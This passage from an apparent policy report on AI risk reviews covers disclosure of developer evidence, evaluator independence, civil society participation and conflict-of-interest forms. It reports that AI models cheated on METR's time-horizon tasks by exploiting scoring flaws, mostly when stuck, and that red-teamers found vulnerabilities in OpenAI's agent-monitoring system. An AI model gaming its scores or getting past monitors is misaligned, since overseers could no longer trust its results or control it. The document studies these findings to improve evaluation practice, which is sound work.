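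Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows how little of the evidence can reach the public even under generous terms. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which is a problem because readers can't check whether they would interpret it differently.

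The consultancy Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, is harder to call independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and explains that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The fee may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but the joint business gives it a direct stake in Anthropic's success.

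OpenAI has let in credible assessors but has not given them what Altman promised. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, but according to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the scheme but argues, rightly it seems, that it falls short of employee-level access.

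Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But it means that OpenAI will know what its staff have told the assessors, and staff have reason to be nervous about that. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, two of whom believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about seven unreleased batches might now hesitate to mention them.

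Narrower exercises have had clearer results. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. On a question as specific as whether a filter works, a panel may learn more from three weeks of trying to break it than from four months of access with a broad brief.

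### Five questions about a company's result

Whichever route a result takes, a panel can put the same five questions to it.

1. Who ran the test? The developer, an evaluator it chose, or someone it had no say over.
2. Who chose what to release? An outside evaluator may have run every test, but the developer may still have decided which ones the public sees.
3. Does the full set of results exist, and has anyone outside the company seen it? The panel should ask for the number of tests even if it can't have the results.
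4. Has anyone repeated the test? The Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and testing its robustness with independent methods. Someone who only confirms the filter's results will catch a slip in the arithmetic. It takes a new test to discover that all the requests were in English.
5. How should the text mark where the result came from?

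A new test works best if the developer can't prepare for it. A developer that sees the prompts in advance could adjust its filter to block exactly those requests. MINT Lab reports that Google has taken part in a pilot in which it cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI employee on the EU's scientific panel, leads AVERI, which ran the pilot.

The fifth question is the one panels can most easily neglect, because the label makes a sentence longer. For the filter, the wording might vary like this:

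| What the panel has | How it could report it |
|---|---|
| Three batches that the developer picked | "The developer reports a failure rate of 3.3% in the tests it released. It has not released all its tests." |
| All ten batches, from the developer | "In the developer's own tests, all of which the panel has seen, the filter failed 10% of the time." |
| An outside test, with access from the developer | "An evaluator that the developer invited found a failure rate of 10%." |
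| Several tests by people with no ties to the developer | "In independent tests, the filter failed about 10% of the time." |

Even the last version keeps the words "in independent tests". Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are good evidence of how a model behaves outside the test settings.

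METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic and tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed a conclusion. It also states what METR did not review, such as whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of its report. A review panel could easily adopt both practices.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like environments that a model has to work out as it goes along. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

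The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that gives a model the task, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model. Its other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

The first two questions have reassuring answers. An outside body ran both tests and released both scores, so neither selective release nor a biased tester explains the 37-point gap. The gap comes from the choice of method, and there are good reasons for either choice. Comparing Astra with a rival's model requires the score from the standard harness, which ARC Prize itself treats as the like-for-like figure. The other score shows what Astra can do with its maker's best tools, which a customer may well use.

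The trouble starts when a writer has room for only one number. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which fits 99.9% and not 62.7%. A sceptic could quote the lower figure just as accurately. A fair sentence for a review would be:

When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software used for all models and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI.

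If space is short, the panel should keep the figure that answers the chapter's question and say which software produced it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

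Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model tries tasks of a certain length ten times. It succeeds without cheating in four runs, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 57% (four out of seven) if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two.

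Counting cheating as failure must therefore give the shortest horizon, and counting it as success the longest. None of the three methods is simply correct. An employer who wants the work done would call a cheat a failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the shortest horizon understates its ability. Dropping the runs assumes that the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. The Hugging Face investigation suggests otherwise, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those whose task was impossible. If Sol also cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes many of its failures and makes the horizon too long.

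There is another reason for caution about the higher figures. METR had warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the three numbers, only 11.3 hours is below that limit. A review could write:

METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours, if cheating counted as failure. Other ways of handling cheating gave estimates of 71 hours and over 270 hours, which are beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

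A panel could shorten this to "roughly 11 hours or more, depending on how cheating is counted", which leaves out the size of the disagreement but isn't misleading. It shouldn't average the three figures, because they measure different things and the average would measure none of them.

In both cases an outside body ran the test, and no company hid anything. A panel that required outside testing but checked nothing else could still have reported either 99.9% and 270 hours or 62.7% and 11.3 hours, which would give readers very different ideas of how capable these models are.

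### Evidence the panel can't publish

Suppose the developer shows the panel all ten batches after the panel agrees not to reveal the private results. The true failure rate is 10%, but the public figure is 3.3%. The agreement prevents the panel from printing 10%, and the panel can't honestly print 3.3% because it now knows that figure is misleading.

The panel can avoid this by agreeing with the developer beforehand on what it may say about evidence it can't show. At a minimum, it needs to be free to write that the published figure does not represent all the developer's tests. If the developer won't agree to this, the panel is better off not seeing the evidence. It could then still report that the developer had released only some of its tests, whereas signing a confidentiality agreement might force it to stay silent about something it knew to be wrong.

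Evaluators have begun to negotiate for this kind of right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency", meaning that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A panel's confidentiality agreement should let it:

- say that it has seen confidential evidence, from whom and of what kind
- say whether a conclusion depends on that evidence
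- say that the company redacted or refused something, and how this affects the conclusion
- reach and publish unfavourable conclusions without permission.

The panel should also consider why the company wants secrecy. Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Commercial information usually stops being sensitive much sooner than instructions for getting round a filter, so the panel could ask for a date after which it may publish the commercial material. A developer that wants to keep its failure rate secret permanently probably has a reason other than competition.

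A panel also has to decide how much to rely on secret evidence. A useful test is whether the conclusion still holds without it. If it does, the panel can cite the public evidence and mention that confidential results support the same conclusion. If it doesn't, the panel should say that readers can't check the finding, and have an intermediary or more than one member examine the data. It should be very reluctant to base a headline finding on secret evidence alone, because sceptical governments would have no reason to accept it.

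Companies will often ask to see the text before publication. It makes sense to agree, within limits, because the developer may notice that the panel has confused two versions of the filter or accidentally described a way round it. The panel can send the developer the paragraphs about its own system and set a deadline. A week seems realistic, since OpenAI took only five days, from 19 to 24 August, to send feedback and redactions on the last major draft of METR's investigation and then its final edits.

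The developer can correct facts and ask the panel to remove secrets that the agreement covers, but it shouldn't have a veto over conclusions or tone. Publishing the developer's comments with the panel's replies would let readers see what the developer tried to change. If the developer will share data only in exchange for the right to approve the report, the panel should decline the data and tell readers why.

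Some requests will fall in between. For example, the developer might ask the panel to replace "the filter failed 10% of the time" with "the filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests". Both are correct and neither reveals a secret. The panel should still choose the wording itself, and in a chapter about risks it would have good reason to keep the first version.

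## Giving civil society organisations a part in the review

A developer's records show what people asked its chatbot to do, but rarely what happened to anyone afterwards. Someone who loses a benefit payment because of a faulty automated check, or whose face appears in a fabricated image, is more likely to contact a union, a helpline or a rights group than the company that built the model. A panel that collects only published research and company data will therefore miss some evidence of harm.

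### What they can add at each stage

Civil society organisations can probably influence a review most while the convener is still setting its scope, because the panel won't look for evidence on harms outside that scope. According to CADE, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for the UN panel to cover economic inequality, political processes, environmental damage and labour markets as well as human rights. The Forum also wanted the panel to examine how harms differ for Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups. A narrow scope can still be right, since a short report on a few risks may be more useful than a long one on everything. But before choosing a narrow scope, the convener should hear from the people who would lose out from it, and the report should list what it doesn't cover.

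When the panel gathers evidence, civil society organisations can pass on the accounts of people affected. If ten warehouse workers tell their union that a scheduling system gives them shifts too close together, the panel has good reason to think that this happens and to look for data on it. The panel can't estimate from these complaints how often it happens, because workers with no complaint don't contact the union. Incident records have the same limitation. A rise in the number of entries in the public AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI announced in November 2020, could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it.

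Non-profits can also test products themselves. A group that works in Swahili might be the first to ask why the developer of the bioweapon filter tested it only in English.

Once there is a draft, civil society organisations can object to wording that companies would leave alone. A developer's staff, for example, have a reason to ask for "in laboratory settings" after every mention of a failure. If nobody with the opposite concern reads the same paragraph, all the comments will push the text in one direction.

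Civil society organisations can also scrutinise the panel from outside. Someone from an environmental group co-wrote the analysis that found manufacturers' wording in the German assessment of glyphosate. This did not require giving the group a seat, but outsiders can do such work only if a panel publishes its sources and its members' interests.

### Counting AI-generated abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse and gets them removed from the internet. Its analysts assessed 451,210 reports of suspected material in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. They have tracked AI-generated material since early 2023. Academics could hardly do this themselves, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries.

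In 2025 the analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440 (CBS News, *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*, 2026). These videos were also more severe, with 65% in the most serious legal category, against 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

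The 14% rise implies that the analysts found about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted in the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025, to roughly 4,600, while videos went from almost nothing to over two-fifths of the total. A review that quoted only the 14% would make the problem look fairly stable, while quoting only the rise in videos, which is over 26,000%, would mean relying on a starting figure of 13 videos in 2024. It would be better to give the numbers of still images and videos for both years.

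These are counts of what the analysts found, so they depend partly on how many analysts there were and where they looked, and they don't measure how much material exists. But before the IWF began counting, a panel would have had little more than individual cases to go on, and the figures are recent enough to be useful. A news item from October 2026 on the page of the IWF's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026) reports that more AI-generated images surfaced between January and June than in all of 2025.

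Non-profits that test AI models are also civil society organisations. One of them, METR, changed the evidence on the Hugging Face attack when its spot check led OpenAI to hand over far more transcripts. But METR depended on OpenAI's permission throughout. The IWF's analysts look for material that is already online, so an AI developer can't end their work by withdrawing access.

### How the biodiversity panel uses unpublished knowledge

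The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Much of what people know about local plants and animals has never appeared in a journal, so IPBES has had to work out how to use other sources.

Its rules date from 2017 and appear in IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017). They divide the work on each assessment into four phases:

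1. People from indigenous and local communities help to define the questions.
2. The authors collect evidence from journals, from "grey literature" (reports published outside journals), and from recorded songs, stories, ceremonies and artwork.
3. The communities comment on drafts.
4. The authors take the findings back to the communities.

Workshops bring authors and community members together to discuss the scope and drafts. In each assessment, a liaison group of authors is responsible for making sure the text reflects the communities' knowledge. Where appropriate, the authors must get the communities' consent before using it.

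A song can count as evidence under these rules, but only if other people can find and cite a recording of it. If nobody has recorded the knowledge, IPBES encourages partner organisations to hold local workshops and write down the results. IPBES bases its confidence in a finding on the quality, quantity and consistency of the evidence, so authors can admit a source without having to accept what it claims.

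Ten outside reviewers examined the first years of this work in IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019). They praised the effort but found that a central part of it, the "participatory mechanism", still didn't exist. It was to be mainly a website through which communities and their organisations could register, find each other and take part in consultations. People had been discussing it since 2013, and governments had agreed in 2017 to set it up. The reviewers warned that IPBES could lose the communities' trust because of the delay. They also criticised IPBES for treating indigenous and local knowledge as one thing. In practice it had concentrated on indigenous knowledge and largely neglected the knowledge of other local people, such as those who manage land.

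Four years later, Athayde, Cariño and colleagues (2023), in *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES functions*, surveyed 16 community members and 18 authors. Both groups thought the workshops worked well. But too few authors in each chapter team worked on this material, so they sometimes left grey literature unread and didn't systematically use the replies to public calls for evidence. Contributors could not always tell how the authors had used their input. The sample was small and consisted of people who had already taken part, so it probably missed those who had given up or never heard of IPBES.

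The latest outside review, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), is more positive. It calls the inclusion of indigenous and local knowledge "a major success", but also finds that some regions and groups had less chance to take part.

The 2022 assessment of how people value nature shows how hard it is to change what a review cites. It had three workshops, a liaison group and an open call for contributions, but *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*, a study by people who had worked on it, found that most of the evidence was still academic literature in English from Western Europe, Canada and the United States. Allowing a review to cite other sources achieves little unless someone has time to find, translate and read them.

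An AI panel with three months to write a report couldn't organise workshops on this scale, but it could ask partners to hold them between editions, for example with people who label training data or people denied loans by automated systems. When a rights group sends a report based on interviews, the panel can ask who chose the cases, how many there were and which ones the group left out, much as it would for a developer's tests.

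### Positions, donors and representation

Advocacy groups often want a review to reach a particular conclusion. A group that campaigns against facial recognition has much more reason to collect cases in which the police arrested the wrong person than cases in which the system worked. If such a group tests a product and publishes only the worst results, the panel should ask for the rest, just as it would ask the developer for unpublished results.

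An organisation may produce good data and also campaign on it. The IWF published its 2025 count alongside a poll in which 82% of UK adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. In January, in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), it had warned that AI tools would become "child sexual abuse machines" without urgent action. A panel can use the count without adopting the slogan or treating the poll as evidence about harm.

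Funding and industry ties can also create conflicts of interest for civil society organisations. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, METR accepted free credits from OpenAI, and the IWF describes itself as working closely with the technology sector. Other groups depend on foundations that already have firm views about AI or may own shares in AI companies. The panel needs to know about these ties, even though they don't make the evidence wrong. It should ask for the amounts as well as the funders' names, because a €50,000 grant is half the income of a group with €100,000 a year but only 0.5% for one with €10 million.

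It's also hard to know whom a group speaks for. An organisation with policy staff in Brussels and Geneva can answer every consultation, while a small association of content moderators in Nairobi may never hear of one. IPBES has had the same difficulty. A respondent to its 2019 review asked "who are the right people to talk for those other knowledge systems?" In 2015, Indigenous participants had complained that IPBES grouped them as "stakeholders" with academics, campaign groups and industry, although they saw themselves as holders of knowledge and rights.

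A panel can't hold elections to decide which civil society organisations represent the public, but it can avoid part of the problem by treating them as sources of evidence and criticism rather than as delegates. If five groups with the same main donor make the same comment on a draft, the panel should treat it as one argument and judge it by the evidence behind it. The panel can then spend some time looking for people who haven't sent comments.

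### The Greenpeace scenario

The best-known dispute about an advocacy group's role in an evidence review began on 9 May 2011, when the IPCC announced that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century with the right policies. The claim came from a new special report that drew on 164 scenarios and examined four in depth. Renewables supplied 77% of energy in 2050 in the most optimistic of the four and 15% in the lowest.

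The IPCC released the full report five weeks later. Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger and long-standing critic of the IPCC, traced the 77% to a paper whose first author, Sven Teske, worked for Greenpeace and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenarios. In *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (Climate Audit, 2011), McIntyre objected that the IPCC had let an activist judge his own work and then put the result in its headline. He pointed out that Greenpeace had published a version of the study jointly with a trade body for the renewable energy industry, and that the IPCC's chair had written the preface. He wanted the IPCC to dismiss everyone in the working group responsible.

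Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired that working group, defended the report in a journal article. The main points of Edenhofer, in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*, were:

- The report and its summary did not endorse any scenario. The press release had caused the misunderstanding, and even that had gone on to describe the full range.
- The German Aerospace Center had carried out the underlying study, and a peer-reviewed journal had published it. The IPCC assessed that paper, not the Greenpeace report.
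- Leading experts will nearly always have written some of the literature they assess. Under the US National Academies' rules, this is not generally a conflict of interest if their work is only part of what the panel reviews.
- The whole chapter team had chosen the four scenarios.
- The IPCC has a duty to reflect a wide range of scientifically credible views, so it invites authors from industry and non-governmental organisations as well as universities.

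In *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011), Carbon Brief agreed that the press release gave too much prominence to one optimistic scenario, but found no evidence that Teske or Greenpeace had influenced the release or the summary. Teske was one of nine lead authors of the chapter, and another came from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica.

The press release had a second problem, unrelated to who wrote the chapter. It didn't mention that its headline figure depended heavily on people using less energy. In the optimistic scenario, the world uses 407 exajoules of energy in 2050, down from roughly 490 in 2008, and renewables supply 314 of them. In the lowest scenario, the world uses 749 exajoules, and the same 314 would be only 42% of the total.

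Edenhofer's reply is convincing on the charge that Greenpeace dictated the report, but weaker on the charge that Teske judged his own work. Although Teske's scenario was one of 164 in the chapter, it was one of only four examined in depth, and the choice of those four mattered a great deal. Peer review had established that the paper was fit to publish, but hadn't considered whether its scenario belonged among the four. Edenhofer's statement that the team made the choice doesn't settle the matter, because Teske was on the team.

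On the day of the announcement, Greenpeace made the two roles harder to separate by quoting Teske in *New IPCC report reveals* (2011) as both its renewable energy director and a lead author of the report.

Nobody knows whether the chapter would have been different without him, as McIntyre conceded in Climate Audit's *Responses from IPCC SRREN* (2011). The IPCC could have avoided most of the argument by having the other authors choose the four scenarios and write the passages about his own. He could still have explained his assumptions to them and worked on the rest of the chapter.

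### Should one rule cover companies and civil society?

When defenders of the IPCC pointed out that people from oil and nuclear companies had also contributed, McIntyre doubted that any of them had assessed their own scenarios, and wrote that it would be equally unacceptable if they had.

There are good arguments for a single rule for both sectors. Conviction can distort judgement just as money can, and someone who has campaigned for a technology for ten years has a lot to lose if a review finds that it doesn't work. IARC already takes this view. It treated the invited specialist at its glyphosate meeting as having a conflict of interest because he worked for an environmental group. The line between the two sectors is also blurred, as the joint publication by Greenpeace and a trade body shows. If a convener bars company staff but welcomes any non-profit, companies will have a reason to fund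 friendly non-profits. A company could also fairly complain if a panel excluded its engineers but let its most committed opponents help write the conclusions.

One argument for treating civil society organisations differently from companies is that the studies of tobacco and drug research measured the effects of company money, and don't show that campaigners bias reviews to a similar degree. Companies also control most of the data about their own systems. A company with an employee on the panel could therefore influence both the panel's conclusions and the data it sees, which few rights groups could do. Civil society organisations also disagree with each other more than AI companies do on questions such as how strictly to regulate AI. For example, a child protection charity may want companies to scan private messages, while a privacy group wants to stop them.

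Applying the same strict rule to everyone would also exclude people because they have been harmed. A man who wrongly lost his benefits because of an automated system has a personal stake in whether the panel finds that such errors are common, but it would be perverse to treat him like the system's developer.

A common rule for companies and civil society organisations need not be strict. The IPCC's rule admitted both Greenpeace and an oil company, and the IPCC relied on large author teams and outside comments to correct their biases. These checks work best when the evidence is public.

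The best solution is probably to apply the same test to everyone and accept that it will affect the two sectors differently. The test is whether the person or her employer stands to gain or lose from a particular finding. An employee of an AI company will have a stake in most chapters, so she shouldn't be a panel member. Someone from a group that campaigns only on facial recognition will have a stake in one chapter, so she can join the panel and leave that chapter to others. If her group campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, she has a stake in nearly every chapter of a report on AI risk and should instead be an invited specialist or an external reviewer. A non-profit that gets most of its income from AI companies should count as tied to industry.

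### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member.

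Access Now made two complaints in its resignation letter. First, it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership, and no sign that membership had changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society groups systematically. Second, it wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

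The second complaint is about losing an argument, which can happen even to an organisation with real influence in a group. Some members of the Partnership sold facial recognition systems and others campaigned against them, so the Partnership was never likely to agree on a ban. The first complaint is more serious, because civil society groups made up most of the membership and yet, in Access Now's experience, had little effect on the companies.

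Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing how an industry works takes a long time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made incremental changes, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a challenge to detect deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video). She also said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name the companies or organisations involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

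Her point about time is reasonable, and Access Now may have left too early to see results. But the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders couldn't check whether rights groups had changed the papers, and couldn't tell who was right. An evidence review could easily have the same problem if it listed many civil society reviewers but never showed what it did with their comments.

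### Signs of real influence

A convener can't promise to agree with anyone, but it can let others check whether participation had any effect. They can look for four things.

1. *Early access to drafts.* Reviewers should see the outline and the first full draft, while the panel can still add a chapter or change what it measures. If they see only a nearly final text, they can correct mistakes but not much else.

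2. *Paid time.* A company's staff comment on drafts during working hours. Athayde and colleagues found that many indigenous and local contributors to IPBES had no employer who would let them do this, even for smaller tasks such as reviewing drafts. IPBES also didn't pay travel costs for experts from its Western group of countries, which kept out indigenous people who live there. Reading a 300-page draft at 20 pages an hour takes 15 hours, or about two working days, before the reviewer has written a word. A flat fee, which the panel pays whatever the reviewer says, would help small groups without rewarding them for agreeing. Money can also help people to produce evidence. A study that the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026) describes recommends funding communities to practise and apply their own knowledge, and making room for real disagreement.

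3. *Published replies to comments.* The panel should publish each substantial comment with its answer, including the reason if it made no change. This lets readers see whether the panel dismissed a good objection. It also shows when an advocacy group got its way without offering evidence.

4. *Changes that readers can trace to a comment.* The panel should note which comments led to which edits. The proportion it accepted isn't enough by itself. Suppose it accepted 60% of the comments from companies and 60% of those from civil society. If companies sent 200 comments and civil society groups sent 50, that makes 120 changes against 30. The 30 might still matter more if the 120 were mostly corrections to dates and product names.

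A nurses' union might read the first draft of the bioweapon filter review and report that the filter also blocks ordinary questions about infections, enclosing 40 examples. The panel can't tell from these how often this happens, but it asks the developer for the figures and adds a paragraph on harmless requests that the filter blocks. Anyone who compares the two drafts can see what the union's comments changed.

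## Declaring and managing interests

A convener can't apply any rule about interests, to companies or to campaigners, without knowing what interests people have. Usually, each candidate declares her interests on a form, someone judges the answers, and the convener accepts the candidate, limits her role or turns her down.

### Why the IPCC adopted a policy in 2011

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. The scandal that led it to adopt one began with an error in its 2007 report, which stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, a group of science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council's *Climate change assessments* describes how two reviewers had queried the glacier passage before publication, without effect.

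Conflicts of interest came up because Pachauri had advised green energy companies and sat on their boards, according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). He rejected the accusation and said he had given away all the money he earned from the boards. The Council recommended a "rigorous" policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports.

The IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) found few models to copy. Most international organisations had written their rules for salaried officials who might profit from a contract, and the group feared that such rules would put off unpaid scientists. It relied mainly on the US National Academies and the WHO. Some governments thought its first draft was too weak, and others thought it was too elaborate. The IPCC adopted the policy in May 2011 and the procedures and form that November (IPCC, 2016).

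The May meeting opened the day after the IPCC announced its renewables report, so the policy came too late to affect the argument about Greenpeace's scenario. The policy might not have helped anyway. The Council had suggested considering how far authors would be reviewing their own work, but neither the current policy nor the form mentions this.

### What experts have to declare

The IPCC (2024) keeps its experts' declaration forms confidential. The WHO publishes a summary of relevant interests, and the European Medicines Agency (2024), which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes the declarations themselves. The three bodies also differ in what they ask experts to declare.

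| | European Medicines Agency | WHO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The present, plus three years for past jobs, consultancy and some research roles | The past four years | The present, including pending job applications |
| Relatives | Spouse or registered partner, children, parents | Spouse or partner, children; others if the expert knows the outcome would affect them | Anyone with a substantial shared interest, such as a sibling |
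| Sum | No minimum | Over $5,000 is "significant" | No set figure; interests must be "significant and relevant" |
| Who judges first | The agency's secretariat | Staff of the unit that runs the meeting | The leadership of the working group |
| What the public sees | Full declaration and CV | Summary of relevant interests | Usually nothing |
| Updates | Every year | For each new meeting or task, and after any change | Every year, and after any change |

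The period that a declaration covers matters a great deal for people who move between universities and companies. Under the IPCC's rules, a consultancy that ended last year doesn't count if it can't reasonably affect the expert's behaviour now, whereas the WHO would count it for four years.

The definition of a company also matters. On its form for vaccine experts, the WHO (2020) treats a research institution as a "commercial entity" if much of its money comes from businesses with an interest in the subject. An AI review using this definition would treat a non-profit laboratory funded mainly by grants from developers as a commercial entity.

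Publishing candidates' declarations lets outsiders spot what a candidate has left out. The WHO gets some of this benefit by publishing candidates' names and short biographies and giving the public at least two weeks to comment. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, recommend that the UN panel be as open as the European Medicines Agency. The main objection is privacy, especially for relatives, who didn't volunteer. A convener could publish the company, the type of interest and a range for the amount, as the WHO often does, and keep the exact figures and relatives' names private.

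### Who judges, and what follows

The European Medicines Agency leaves its staff relatively little discretion, because a table sets out how each kind of interest affects each role. A current employee of a drug company can't take part in anything. Someone whose university receives a company grant for her work can be an ordinary committee member, but can't lead the assessment of that company's products.

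WHO staff have to weigh, in each case, how far the interest might sway the expert, whether they could find someone else, and whether they can protect the decision from her influence. They can then let her take part with the interest disclosed, or exclude her from some or all of the work. This is more flexible than a table, but the staff who decide also need the meeting to go ahead.

At the IPCC, the working group's leaders discuss a conflict of interest with the expert, who might sell her shares or step aside from the affected part of the work. Difficult cases go to a committee. The 2011 task group had proposed five outside specialists for it, but the IPCC chose the elected members of its own Executive Committee and two lawyers from its parent bodies. The IPCC (2018) requires committee members to step aside from cases about themselves or close colleagues, but the committee works in confidence,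 so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

For an AI review, a small committee with some outside members seems better suited to decide how to handle experts' interests than the chair who picked the experts. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee. The committee could start from a published table like the European Medicines Agency's and give written reasons for any departure from it.

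Recusal also needs a definition. At the European Medicines Agency it means taking no part in discussion, final deliberation or voting, and the agency records the restriction in its published minutes. An AI panel should also bar the recused member from drafting or editing the relevant passage. Otherwise, a member recused from discussing a bioweapon filter could still change "fails" to "can fail" in the shared document.

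Annual updates are too slow for a panel that writes a report in three months. It would be safer to ask members whether their interests have changed at the start of every meeting, and again before they approve the final text. False declarations should also have consequences. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has a "breach of trust" procedure for members who fail to declare an interest.

### What an AI form should add

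Conveners tend to adapt declaration forms from medicine. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, took a form that the WHO used for malaria and adapted it for experts on AI in health. Such a form would cover salaries, fees and patents well enough, but a form for an AI review should also cover six other things.

*Unlisted shares and options.* A candidate may honestly write that her shares have no market value because they are not publicly traded. The form should ask for the number of shares, the price at the last known sale and whether she is free to sell. For options, it should also ask for the price at which she can buy. Suppose her option covers 2,000 shares at €40 each, and the shares last sold for €50. If she could use the option today, it would be worth €20,000. If the share price fell by 5%, to €47.50, the option's value would fall by a quarter, to €15,000. Someone with €20,000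 of ordinary shares would lose only €1,000. The European Medicines Agency already lists options and restricted stock units (shares that an employee receives later) as financial interests.

Computing credits are gifts of computer time, and a laboratory may depend on them more than on cash. The IPCC asks about equipment and other support in kind, which probably covers credits, but some candidates won't think to declare them unless the form mentions them by name. The form should also ask for the credits' normal price and the share of the laboratory's computing they provide.

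Early access to models is easy for a company to give and may be worth a lot to a researcher who wants to publish first. The important detail is whether the company can withdraw it, because a professor whose next two papers depend on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it has never paid her.

A candidate may have signed a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise a company. The convener needs to know whether any such agreement would stop the candidate from describing evidence or supporting an unfavourable conclusion. Some agreements may themselves be secret, so the form should allow the answer "I am not free to say", and the convener should treat that answer as a yes.

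The IPCC counts a pending job application as an interest. The European Medicines Agency goes further and suspends a member from the day she says she intends to join a company, even if she has signed nothing. An AI review should also ask about job offers and serious talks, since a company may approach an expert who hasn't applied.

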